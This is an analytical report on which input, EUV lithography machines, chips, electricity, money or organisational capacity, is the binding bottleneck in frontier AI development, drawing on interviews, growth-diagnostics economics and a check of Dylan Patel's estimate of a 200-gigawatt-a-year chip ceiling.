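# Which Input Is the Binding Bottleneck in Frontier AI Development

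## The inputs to frontier AI and the dispute over which is scarce

Frontier AI development means building the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies, called frontier labs, have models at or near that level, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead. A lab needs skilled people, money and a great deal of compute, which is the computing power used to develop, train and run AI models. Labs can buy only as much compute as exists, and it comes from a long supply chain that starts with machines for printing circuits on silicon.

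Demand has outrun that chain. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), estimates that demand for AI computing power has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and she finds strain at every stage from chip factories to the electricity grid. The binding bottleneck is the input that would raise output most if there were a little more of it, while more of the others would add little. A bakery with one oven and a full storeroom, for example, gains nothing from more flour. Rostoum's candidate is compute, but compute is the product of the whole chain, and the dispute is largely about which link limits it.

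### From lithography machine to AI chip

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a silicon disc on which a factory builds patterns of transistors layer by layer. Lithography prints these patterns. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes the lithography machine as essentially a projector. It shines light through a mask that carries the blueprint, and its optics shrink the image onto the light-sensitive wafer. Then the wafer moves slightly and the machine prints another copy.

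Shorter wavelengths print smaller features. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. EUV light is hard to make. Lasers hit falling droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that gives off the light. The best DUV machines print finer features without a shorter wavelength by using immersion, in which the light passes through a layer of water between lens and wafer. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* dates this technique to 2003. Chipmakers can print still finer patterns by multipatterning, which means printing one layer in several passes, but this takes extra machine time and each pass has to line up with the one before.

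The Dutch firm ASML dominates this link. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, put its share of the market for immersion DUV machines at 98.7%, and no other company sells EUV machines. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, according to its *EUV lithography systems*. Output is small for such a large industry. ASML (2026) estimated that it could make around 65 of its mainstream EUV machines that year, and it planned to increase that capacity by 30% in 2027.

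The machines go to chip factories, or fabs. Each generation of fab technology is called a node and is named in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm). The number is now more a label than a measurement, but a smaller one means a newer process that packs transistors more densely. Low and colleagues put the limit of immersion DUV with multipatterning at 7 nm; finer nodes need EUV in practice. Fabs still use the older machines at those finer nodes. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Dylan Patel*) that a 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 layers of lithography, about 20 of which use EUV.

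A fab's useful output also depends on its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A fab with twice the yield of another makes twice as many working chips from the same machines and number of wafers, so a count of machines or wafers gives only an upper bound on production.

Taiwan's TSMC dominates the market for making chips to other companies' designs. It held a record 72.5% of that market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports shares of 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for the Chinese firm SMIC from the same data. These shares cover contract-made chips of every kind, so they are a poor guide to AI. According to Rostoum, virtually every frontier model relies on TSMC's advanced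 chips. SMIC is close to Samsung in sales but not in technology. Low and colleagues report that China's most advanced node in June 2026 was 7 nm, which TSMC began producing in 2018, while TSMC was producing at 2 nm.

A processor also has to receive data fast enough to stay busy, so high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked in layers and placed right beside it. Three companies supply HBM to Nvidia: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Joining the processor and memory into one unit is a separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging, which TSMC also dominates with its CoWoS process.

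The company that sells an AI chip under its own name usually makes none of these parts. Dwarkesh Patel summarised the sequence for Nvidia, the largest seller, in his April 2026 interview *Jensen Huang*. Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, which makes the processors and packages them with the memory, and other firms in Taiwan then assemble the chips into racks. Google has its own AI chip, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. A lab can therefore avoid relying on Nvidia, as Anthropic and Google largely have, but the newest TPU and Trainium chips are made on the same TSMC 3 nm lines as Nvidia's. Competition between designers therefore does little to ease constraints further up the supply chain. Only Huawei, whose Ascend chips serve the Chinese market, relies on a largely separate set of fabs.

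### From AI chip to trained model

The industry measures the data centres that house AI chips by the electricity they can draw. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a gigawatt of AI capacity is enough chips, with their cooling and networking, to use that much power when running. Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs about $50 billion to build and about $10 billion a year to rent. Filling it with Rubin, the generation of chips that Nvidia announced in 2026, takes some 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory. Memory therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the wafers. Producing them all would occupy about three and a half EUV machines for a year.

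Gigawatts are a convenient but imprecise measure of computing capacity, since newer chips do more work with the same power. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, claims that the company's Blackwell chips are 35 to 50 times as energy efficient as the previous generation, Hopper. That figure comes from the seller, but even a tenth of that gain would mean that a gigawatt of Blackwell chips does 3.5 to 5 times as much work as a gigawatt of Hopper chips.

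Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta dominate data centre construction. SemiAnalysis forecast their combined capital spending for 2026 at $600 billion, part of it for turbines and buildings that will come into use years later. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent capacity from these companies and others such as CoreWeave and Oracle. By Dylan Patel's estimate, each had roughly 2 to 2.5 gigawatts of capacity in March 2026, while the United States alone was adding about 20 gigawatts that year.

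A lab spends its compute in three ways. Researchers run experiments, many of them small training runs, to find out which methods are worth using. The lab then uses the best of these methods in a final training run, which produces the model it will release. Finally, the lab uses compute for serving, or inference, which means running the model for the people and companies who use it.

Serving customers uses the same chips as research and takes more of them as sales grow, so a lab can double its compute without easing the shortage for its researchers. Patel worked through the numbers for Anthropic, which was adding about $6 billion of annualized revenue each month in early 2026, or $60 billion over ten months at that rate. At the company's reported margins, serving that added business would require about $40 billion a year of rented compute, or four gigawatts, before any increase in compute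 for research.

Research staff are the one link that no company or country dominates the way ASML or TSMC does. Huang says that half of the world's AI researchers are in China, but the figure warrants some caution because he wants permission to sell chips to them. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that China is not held back by a lack of people who can train a model. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* notes that the Chinese lab DeepSeek built a model that rivalled American systems in January 2025 with a team educated entirely in China.

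### Three answers

Dylan Patel expects ASML's EUV lithography machines to become the binding constraint by 2028 or 2029, because the machines depend on thousands of specialised suppliers who cannot expand quickly and have not seriously tried.

One argument against lithography being the limit is that larger numbers of weaker chips can do the work of advanced ones. Huang argues that a country with abundant electricity can link together four or ten times as many 7 nm chips. He also argues that no supply chain shortage lasts longer than two or three years.

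The organisational answer is that the scarce input is the ability to combine people, money and suppliers into production at scale, at every stage from chipmaking machines to finished models. The analyst Dan Wang comes closest to this view, though his subject here is manufacturing in general. According to the newsletter Programmable Mutter, he argues that American policymakers neglect process knowledge, the know-how held by communities of working engineers.

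These answers conflict less often than their supporters suggest, because they are partly about different things. Dylan Patel forecasts how much compute the world can build by 2030. Huang's point about linking 7 nm chips concerns China, while his point about short-lived shortages applies generally, and a reader could accept either without the other. Wang compares two countries' manufacturing capacity.

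### The world's limit, a lab's limit and a country's limit

The world's total compute can grow only as fast as the supply of its scarcest input. For some years the AI industry got around this limit by taking over chip and memory capacity that had served phones and personal computers. Dylan Patel thinks that reserve has run out, now that Nvidia is the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. From here on, each input's lead time matters, the time between deciding to add capacity and having it in use. He puts the build time at less than a year for a data centre and two to three years for a fab.

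Patel and Huang's disagreement about the world's limit concerns a fairly short period. If Huang's estimate of two or three years is right, the supply of EUV machines should catch up with demand by about 2029, just when Patel expects it to become the tightest constraint. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026) reported ASML's October 2026 warning that its planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, which is consistent with both forecasts.

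A single lab, by contrast, competes for a share of a world supply it takes as fixed, so its limit is often money, willingness to commit, or when it signed its contracts. OpenAI was unable to close deals for about four months because suppliers doubted that it could pay, and those doubts went away after it raised $110 billion. Anthropic held back from large commitments for fear of bankruptcy. Its sales then grew faster than it had planned for, so it had to look for capacity late and from providers it would once have passed over. Late capacity is expensive. Some labs agreed to pay up to $2.40 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip that costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run.

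Google's case is odder because it designs its own chips. According to Patel, Google agreed to sell about a million TPUs to Anthropic, then saw demand for its own models jump soon afterwards. When it asked TSMC for more chips, it was told that 2026 was sold out apart from perhaps another 5 to 10%. Patel acknowledges that he inferred this from wafer orders and data-centre records. If his account is roughly right, Google had plenty of cash and first-rate researchers but ran short of chips because it underestimated its own demand. All of these episodes changed who had the world's chips without changing the total supply.

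For China and the United States, the question is relative, and an input can be decisive for the gap between them without limiting AI development worldwide. EUV machines show how a global limit can differ from a national one. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has let none into China since 2019, as Low and colleagues recount. If ASML doubled its output tomorrow, the world could develop more AI, but China would gain nothing directly and would probably fall further behind. China's constraint is access to the machines, or the ability to build its own, whatever the global supply.

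The scarce input in the United States may be electricity. Rostoum argues that the country has the capital and the engineers but increasingly lacks power, with waits of years for a grid connection, while China lacks advanced chips. Huawei, for example, was aiming to make 600,000 of its top Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Huang agrees with her about American power but thinks China has enough chips. Dylan Patel doubts that power will hold the United States back for long, because power plants and data centres are far simpler to build than fabs.

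In a passage that the Lowy Institute quotes, Wang warns that unless the United States builds more power and revives its manufacturing, China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck. So although he comes nearest of the writers here to the organisational answer, he accepts that compute is the constraint for now, and expects manufacturing and the ability to put AI to use to matter more later.

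## How to identify the scarce input in a technology race

A frontier lab would take more chips, power, money and researchers if they were free, so all of them are scarce in the everyday sense. To find the bottleneck, an analyst has to work out what a little more of each would achieve. Economists call this an input's shadow price, or the extra output from one more unit, regardless of what that unit costs. An expensive input can therefore have a shadow price of zero, while the bottleneck can be something cheap.

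Comparing inputs requires a common measure, because one more EUV machine is not equivalent to one more memory chip. The usual choices are 1% more of each input or an extra million dollars spent on each. The comparison also requires a definition of output. A cloud company may want sales, while a lab wants the most capable model and a government wants a lead over another country, so a thousand more chips could matter a great deal to one and very little to another.

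### How easily one input replaces another

In the simplest case, production uses inputs in fixed proportions. Suppose every AI chip takes one processor and eight stacks of memory, and a company has 100 processors and 720 stacks. It can make 90 chips, the smaller of 100 and 720 ÷ 8. Eight more stacks would let it make another chip. More processors would not increase output, so the shadow price of a processor is zero, even if it is the most expensive part. Once the company has 800 stacks, more memory would not increase output either unless it also got more processors.

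Most production is more flexible than this. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model AI research with a standard formula for the general case, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (wA^r + (1 − w)B^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, A and B are the amounts of the two inputs (compute and researchers, in their case), and w is the weight on the first. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. As σ approaches zero, the formula becomes the minimum rule for fixed proportions. At σ = 1 the formula is undefined as written, so economists use its limit, A^w × B^(1 − w). Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and output can keep growing quickly when only one of them grows. Below 1 they are complements, and holding either one fixed caps output.

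With two equally weighted inputs and one unit of each, output is 1. If σ is 2, then r is ½, and doubling one input raises output to (½ × √2 + ½)², or about 1.46. If σ is 0.2, then r is −4, and the same doubling raises output to only about 1.17.

| Change to one input | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | +46% | +17% |
| Multiplied by ten | +333% | +19% |
| Halved | −27% | −41% |

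With the lower elasticity, increasing one input tenfold instead of doubling it adds only about two percentage points to the gain in output. After the doubling, 1% more of the input still at one unit raises output by 0.94%, while 1% more of the doubled input raises it by 0.06%, so the scarcer input is clearly a bottleneck. With an elasticity of 2, the corresponding figures are 0.41% and 0.59%, and the scarcer input is not a bottleneck.

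Much of the dispute about AI concerns how easily one input can substitute for another. Dylan Patel's lithography forecast assumes that little else will be able to do the work of an EUV machine by 2028 or 2029. Huang's argument about China, by contrast, assumes that chip quality and quantity can substitute for each other.

Economists can estimate an elasticity of substitution from how buyers respond to prices. If researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of compute, and labs respond by using 20% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is about 2. Whitfill and Wu apply this method to four labs, and their estimates range from easy substitution to almost none, depending on how they define the inputs. The method relies on prices that reflect scarcity, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the market for AI chips is not competitive, because Nvidia has such a large share.

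Substitution also gets easier with time. A lab that has written its software for one kind of chip can do little with another kind next week, but it could rewrite the software within a year or two. An elasticity measured over a few months will therefore usually understate how easily people can substitute over a decade.

### Four tests for a binding constraint

Shadow prices are rarely visible, and economists who advise developing countries have spent two decades looking for indirect signs of them. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, started from the problem of governments that faced long lists of recommended reforms and could carry out only a few. They proposed that a government should look for the constraint whose removal would do most for growth, and leave the rest for later. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, set out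 how to apply the idea. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, summarises their approach as four signs that a constraint is binding:

- its shadow price is high;
- relaxing it moves output;
- people are trying to get round it;
- those who need little of the scarce input do better than those who need much.

A high shadow price is a better sign that an input is scarce than a low quantity, as Brazil and El Salvador show. In the 1990s both countries saved and invested little, and both had poorly schooled workforces. But in 1998 Brazil's overnight interest rate was over 30% after inflation, and the country paid a spread of more than 12 percentage points on its foreign bonds. El Salvador paid some of the lowest rates in the region, and its banks had so much spare money that they lent it to firms in neighbouring countries. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a lack of savings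 was holding Brazil back, whereas El Salvador lacked projects worth investing in.

For AI, the equivalent evidence would be chips that rent for well above the cost of owning and running them, or researcher pay that rises much faster than pay for similar work elsewhere. But market prices can mislead. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) gives the example of subsidised electricity in a country with power cuts, where the price is low even though power is scarce.

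Microsoft rations compute similarly. It serves its own Copilot products first, then its research, and leaves the remainder for customers of its cloud service, Azure, according to The Next Web's *Nadella won't call it a bubble* (July 2026). Azure's price list wouldn't show this, so where sellers ration, queues and sold-out order books are better evidence of scarcity than prices. For example, TSMC reportedly told Google that 2026 was almost sold out, though this is evidence for only one company and one year.

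If an input is scarce, output should rise when more of it becomes available. El Salvador provided something close to an experiment. Money sent home by emigrants rose sharply, which gave the country more savings to invest, but total investment hardly changed, and domestic saving fell by almost as much as the money from emigrants rose. If savings had been the constraint, investment should have risen.

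In January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, estimated that Azure would have grown by more than 40%, instead of 39%, if the company had given it the chips kept for other uses. This is good evidence that a shortage of working chips limited Microsoft's cloud sales at that time. It is much weaker evidence about what limits AI development, because a chip that serves an Azure customer may do nothing to make models more capable.

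The test is harder to apply to the whole world because chips, staff, power and spending have all grown together, so it is difficult to tell which of them produced better models. Sudden changes with an outside cause, such as an export ban or a factory fire, are more informative because they cut the supply of one input and leave the others roughly as they were.

Spending on workarounds can be a sign that an input is scarce. Microsoft has sought capacity from its competitors. The Next Web reports that Amazon provided some after a run of outages at Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and that Microsoft considered leasing from Oracle but decided against it over security and compliance concerns. Chinese chipmakers similarly use multipatterning in place of EUV. The amount a company spends on a workaround is a rough minimum for what the constraint costs it. But a company may also work around a supplier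 to avoid paying its profit margin. Google would have had that reason to design its TPU even if Nvidia could have delivered unlimited chips immediately.

One sign that an input is scarce is that those who need little of it do well. In the World Bank blog post *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, Hahn quotes Hausmann's example of the Sahara, where camels, which need little water, thrive, while hippopotamuses, which need a lot, are scarce. This suggests that water limits animal life in the desert, and an observer can infer this without measuring any water.

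If compute is the scarce input to AI, developers whose methods use compute efficiently should gain ground on those whose methods waste it. If access to EUV machines is what limits China, Chinese firms should do well in chips that older machines can print and badly in the most advanced ones. SMIC fits this pattern, with sales close to Samsung's but technology years behind TSMC's. But the pattern would look much the same if SMIC had the machines and lacked the skill to use them.

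Rodrik warned that successful firms may be the wrong ones to ask about constraints because, like camels in a desert, they have succeeded by needing little of whatever is scarce. Hahn replied that a camel would probably still worry about water, and suggested separating the constraints on existing firms from those that stop new firms from appearing. The distinction matters for AI because much of the testimony comes from executives of leading companies, while start-ups that failed for lack of researchers are no longer around to be interviewed. The executives have already found money and capable researchers, so it is natural for them to complain about chips and power.

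### Combining the evidence

None of these signs is conclusive, and Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner treat them as evidence to combine by Bayes' rule. An analyst starts with a prior probability that an input is the bottleneck, then estimates how much more likely each sign is if that input is the bottleneck than if it isn't.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 25% probability that an input is the bottleneck. High prices for the input would appear in 80% of cases where it is the bottleneck and 40% of cases where it is not, perhaps because the seller has little competition. Observing high prices raises the probability only to 40%. The analyst then finds that output jumped when supply of the input did. If this symptom is independent of high prices and would appear in 80% of cases where the input is the bottleneck but only 10% of cases where it is not, the probability rises to about 84%. One symptom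 that is rare under other explanations can be stronger evidence than several that are common under them.

Avinash Dixit, an economist whose comments Lippolis summarises, wanted researchers to establish such probabilities from past cases. That is reasonable for developing countries because there are many of them. But there are only a few frontier labs and one world AI industry, so the probabilities for AI are mostly educated guesses. They are least reliable for the bottleneck of the industry as a whole, because there is no other world AI industry to compare it with.

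Rodriguez, another critic Lippolis cites, asked why a government should remove one constraint entirely when it could halve two. The objection has some force for AI, because the next limit may be only slightly higher than the first. In the example of processors and memory, unlimited memory would raise output only from 90 chips to 100. A fund spending on AI supply chains would want to know the second and third limits as well as the first.

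### Lead time

All four tests describe a constraint as it is now or was recently. To forecast, an analyst also needs the input's lead time, which can matter more than the current size of the shortage.

This is partly because forecasting errors compound. Suppose suppliers expect demand to double every year, but it grows by a factor of 2.5. An input that takes one year to add will meet 80% of demand when it arrives. An input that takes three years will meet only about half, because suppliers will have planned for eight times the original demand and customers will want almost sixteen times. The second shortfall is larger only because those suppliers had to forecast further ahead.

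Money shortens some delays considerably. Microsoft said in an earnings call reproduced by Stock Alarm that over one fiscal year it had cut the time between receiving new chips and putting them to work by nearly half in its largest regions. It expected to need about two years to double its total capacity. Building fabs takes longer still, and developing new suppliers for the machines inside them may take even longer.

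Lead times also depend on who faces the bottleneck. A lab with enough money can rent another company's chips within months, even when increasing the world's supply takes years. A country under an embargo may have to develop its own machines, and extra money may speed that up only a little.

### Cost shares, monopolies and passing shortages

The input on which an industry spends most may not be the one that limits it, although a result in economics called Hulten's theorem gives some support for using spending as a guide. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) illustrates the theorem with a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending in an economy. If the technology's productivity falls by 10%, total output falls by 2%, which is the share of spending multiplied by the size of the change.

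But the theorem applies only to small changes, and only after the whole economy has adjusted to them. If every product needed an input in fixed proportion and nobody had time to adjust, losing 10% of that input would cut output by 10%, however small its share of spending. Lithography might be such a case. EUV machines are a small part of the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity, but that doesn't settle whether they are the bottleneck.

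The rule is less accurate for large shocks. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) simulated the American economy 10,000 times, with good and bad shocks to individual industries equally likely. When the elasticity was 1, the shocks cancelled out on average. With elasticities estimated from data, which make industries' inputs complements, bad shocks in bottleneck industries raised prices steeply, while good shocks helped much less. The worked example above shows the same asymmetry, since with an elasticity of 0.2, halving an input cuts output by 41% and doubling it adds 17%. Taking a complementary input away from a country can therefore do more harm than an equal addition would do good.

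Debt and poor information also make spending a less reliable guide to an industry's importance. In the model of *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026), an industry with a small share of the economy can have a large effect on welfare when firms pay to borrow and cannot fully observe the shocks that hit other firms.

Monopolies are easy to mistake for bottlenecks because both tend to produce high prices and worried customers. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines gives it power over its customers, but a sole seller can have plenty of spare capacity. If ASML did, another machine would add nothing to the world's output of chips. Similarly, Hausmann and colleagues argue that a country's highest tax may fall on something that hardly affects growth. In their example, abolishing heavy taxes on foreign borrowing would achieve almost nothing because few people in the country want to invest.

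Delivery times help distinguish a monopoly from a bottleneck. A monopolist with spare capacity charges a lot but delivers promptly, while a bottleneck leaves customers waiting even when they are willing to pay. A monopolist that is slow to expand can also be a bottleneck. Bottlenecks can occur even in markets with many sellers, such as electricity, if none of them can expand quickly. Monopoly matters more for limits on one country than for limits on the whole world. The Netherlands could keep EUV machines out of China because no other country had a company that sold them.

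The scarce input can also change over time. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had chips in its inventory that it could not plug in, as TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reported. Microsoft lacked "warm shells", buildings with power ready for the chips, so another chip was worth almost nothing to it at that moment. Two months later Hood explained how much more Azure would have grown if it had received more of the chips already running. By July, The Next Web reported, executives were describing a general shortage of compute. The report does not separate chips from buildings, so the original shortage may have persisted or a new one may have replaced it. Either way, Microsoft's idle chips in November did not mean that it would have computing capacity to spare the following summer.

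The Dominican Republic is a clearer and longer example. It grew quickly for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues argue that growth itself raised the shadow price of sound institutions, until weak institutions became the main constraint. An analyst looking for the binding constraint in the middle of the boom could easily have missed the weak institutions.

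Lippolis doubts that any diagnostic method can predict constraints that appear later. If he is right, today's prices cannot confirm or refute Dylan Patel's forecast for lithography. The forecast depends on how many machines ASML's suppliers can support by 2028 and how much demand grows by then. Prices in 2026 affect both only indirectly, by influencing what people build.

### Why organisational capacity is hard to test

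Organisational capacity is harder to measure than chips or machines because it has no natural unit and nobody sells it separately. Economists can sometimes value an input without a market price. For example, they estimate the value of schooling by comparing the wages of workers with similar experience, and Santos and Hani report that an extra year typically adds 5 to 8% to pay. No similar wage exists for organisational capacity. When a company buys a successful rival, the price covers the rival's working habits, but also its patents, customers and perhaps a monopoly.

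The other tests also have problems. An experimenter cannot double a firm's organisational capacity without changing its staff or equipment. Firms do hire whole teams or form joint ventures to make up for a lack of organisational capacity, but they may also do so simply to gain skilled people. Comparing simple products with complicated ones is more promising. China has produced competitive AI models, which a fairly small team can train, but has no EUV machine on the market, which requires thousands of suppliers. A shortage of coordination could explain this difference, but so could lithography taking longer to learn or export controls cutting off essential parts.

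As a result, people tend to infer organisational capacity from whatever the other inputs fail to explain. Workers in the Mexican state of Chiapas, for example, had 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the Mexican average in 2010, but this does not fully explain their low pay. They earned 35.8% less than people elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin, and differences in school quality did not account for the gap. A lack of local know-how is a plausible explanation, but poor roads or distance from customers could produce the same gap.

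Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. According to Santos and Hani, decades of studies have found that physical capital and education explain only part of the difference in output between rich and poor countries. Economists call the rest total factor productivity. It may reflect good organisation, but it also includes every input that the researchers measured badly or left out. Similarly, if one lab gets a better model than another from the same estimated compute, the reason could equally be better management, better data, luck or a mistake in the estimate.

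A shortage of organisation may not even show up in pay or vacancies. Lippolis reports an objection by the economists Philippe Aghion and Steven Durlauf that growth diagnostics cannot deal with an input that lacks both supply and demand. A country with no advanced chip industry has few people who know how to run a fab, and no fabs to hire them. Their pay will be unremarkable and there will be no vacancies, although the country could not build the industry without them.

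Organisational capacity can still be studied. Hausmann, Santos and colleagues (2022) examined the "agglomeration of collective knowhow" in Namibia as a possible constraint of its own, alongside finance and government failures. For AI, that would mean measuring organisation separately from the success it is supposed to explain. Researchers could compare the yields of fabs with the same machines, or the time that companies with the same budget take to bring a plant to full production. Even these measures pick up some differences in staff and suppliers. They would be most convincing if someone used them to predict which firm would do better with the next generation of machines, before either had tried.

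## The case for lithography machines

The case for lithography as the limit comes mainly from Dylan Patel's March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Patel expects other shortages to hold back chip output in 2026 and 2027, but he thinks companies can fix most of them by building. Amazon, for example, has put up a data centre in eight months. Patel forecasts that EUV lithography machines will limit the world's total supply of AI chips by 2028 or 2029, because he thinks ASML can make so few of them. His estimates are about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and only a little over 100 a year by 2030, even if ASML's suppliers expanded very aggressively.

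### How an EUV machine works

The tin droplets in the light source are about 25 microns across, roughly a third of the width of a human hair, and a generator shoots them out at 70 metres a second. According to ASML, a weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, then a much stronger one vaporises it into a plasma at about 500,000 degrees. Patel described three pulses. ASML is developing a three-pulse source, but according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*, no machine on sale has it yet.

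The plasma radiates in all directions, so a curved mirror around it gathers the light and sends it into the rest of the machine. The machine keeps the light in a vacuum and steers it with mirrors, because air and glass both absorb EUV light. An ordinary mirror would absorb most of it too, so the German optics firm Zeiss coats its mirrors with many thin, alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. (Patel, speaking from memory, named ruthenium instead of silicon.) Each boundary between layers reflects only a little light, but the right spacing makes the reflections reinforce one another. A small error in the thickness or curvature of the layers spoils the image. Even a perfect mirror loses some of the light, which is one reason the power of the source limits how fast the machine can work.

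The mask and the wafer each ride on a moving platform called a stage. During an exposure, the stages sweep in opposite directions while light scans the pattern onto one rectangle of the wafer. That rectangle measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*. The machine repeats this dozens of times per wafer. Patel says the stages accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity. A machine that handles 220 wafers an hour finishes one about every 16 seconds.

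Between one exposure and the next, the fab deposits, etches and cleans material on the wafer, sometimes for days. The next layer must still line up precisely with the last, or the holes that carry current between layers will miss the wires they should join. Engineers call this alignment "overlay". Patel puts the total error a fab can tolerate at around 3 nanometres. The machine's own share has to be much smaller, because errors from each part add up. *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, from Tom's Hardware, gives 1.1 nanometres for ASML's NXE:3600D, the main model of recent years, and 0.9 for its successor, the NXE:3800E. To achieve this, the machine measures every wafer and adjusts its mirrors and stages accordingly.

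### From machines to gigawatts

Patel counts passes through an EUV machine, each of which exposes a whole wafer once. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, and at 20 passes per wafer these take 1.1 million passes. It also needs 6,000 wafers at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory, which bring the total to about 2 million passes. Patel did not say how the remaining passes divide between 5 nm and memory wafers, but if a 5 nm wafer takes about as many passes as a 3 nm one, his total implies between four and five passes per memory wafer.

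He assumes that a machine gets through 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this up to three and a half machines per gigawatt. A machine lasts many years, so the same machines can supply another gigawatt the next year.

Patel estimates that the world will have about 700 EUV machines by the end of 2030, counting the 250 to 300 already in fabs and ASML's expected output. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, they could supply 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if they made nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by then, or about a quarter of that total. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI, and Elon Musk has talked of putting 100 gigawatts a year into space. Together these come to more than 250 gigawatts a year,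 though they are ambitions and estimates rather than paid orders.

The ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year is high, about ten times what the United States was adding in 2026. AI could still grow after reaching it, but the supply of new chips, measured in gigawatts, could then grow only as fast as the machines increased in number and speed. On Patel's figures, the number of machines would be growing by about 16% a year in 2030, a sharp slowdown for an industry used to doubling.

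### How firm the 200 gigawatts are

Most of the inputs to this calculation are uncertain, and some could be wrong by a factor of two. Each row of the table except the last changes one input, and all rows assume a fleet of 700 machines.

| Assumption | Ceiling in 2030 (GW a year) |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures, before rounding | 207 |
| 160 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 442 |
| 220 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 607 |
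| 25 passes per 3 nm wafer instead of 20 | 182 |
| Twice as many passes per memory wafer | 149 |
| Half of machine time goes to AI | 103 |
| 160 wafers an hour, and half of machine time goes to AI | 221 |

The speed of the machines matters most. Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is less than half the speed ASML advertises. The 3600D is rated at 160 wafers an hour, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond* gives 195 for the 3800E, or 220 with an upgrade.

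Patel did not explain the gap, but there are good reasons for some of it. ASML rates the 3800E's speed at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre on its product page, *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*. The dose is the amount of light that reaches each part of the wafer, and layers that need more take longer to expose. Fabs also lose time changing masks and running test wafers, and they still use older, slower machines. An average well below the rated speed is therefore plausible for the present fleet.

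Patel's calculation is less plausible for 2030 because, for simplicity, it leaves out improvements in speed. ASML expects its next model, the 3800F, to handle more than 260 wafers an hour from around 2027. If real speeds stay at the same fraction of rated speeds, the successors to machines that process 75 wafers an hour today will process about 120. These newer machines would make up more than half of the fleet by 2030, raising the average to about 100 wafers an hour and the ceiling for 700 machines to about 275 gigawatts. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, ASML is also working on a 1,000-watt light source that would allow 330 wafers an hour, but expects it to be ready for mass production only by 2030, which may be too late to help much this decade.

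The number of EUV passes per wafer is more likely to rise than fall. ASML told investors in July 2026 that memory makers were replacing DUV multipatterning with single EUV exposures, according to Benzinga's transcript, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The change saves them money but uses more EUV time per wafer.

ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, could ease the shortage of mainstream machines that Patel expects. Their optics gather light from a wider range of angles and so print finer lines. Malik reports in *The Future Of EUV* that Intel has found one High-NA exposure can replace three on a mainstream machine. But TSMC has said it will not use High-NA for its 1.6 nm or 1.4 nm nodes. It plans to print the finest layers with several passes on mainstream machines, which adds to the demand for them.

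AI's share of machine time is the weakest part of the argument. Phones, personal computers and ordinary servers need EUV too, and Patel acknowledges that AI will not get all of the capacity. His figures suggest that AI had a fairly small share in 2026. Making the chips for the roughly 20 gigawatts that the United States was adding would occupy about 70 machines, or a quarter of those installed when he spoke. This is only a rough check, since many of those chips were older than Rubin and other countries were building as well, but it is hard to reconcile with his view that phones and computers have little capacity left to give up. Nvidia can be TSMC's largest customer while most of the world's EUV machines are making other chips. Some of those machines are in fabs that could not easily switch to AI chips, but a high enough price would probably free up others.

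The last row of the table shows that a low figure for speed and a high one for AI's share nearly cancel out, so Patel's 200 gigawatts may be roughly right even if both inputs are wrong. It could also be off by a factor of two in either direction.

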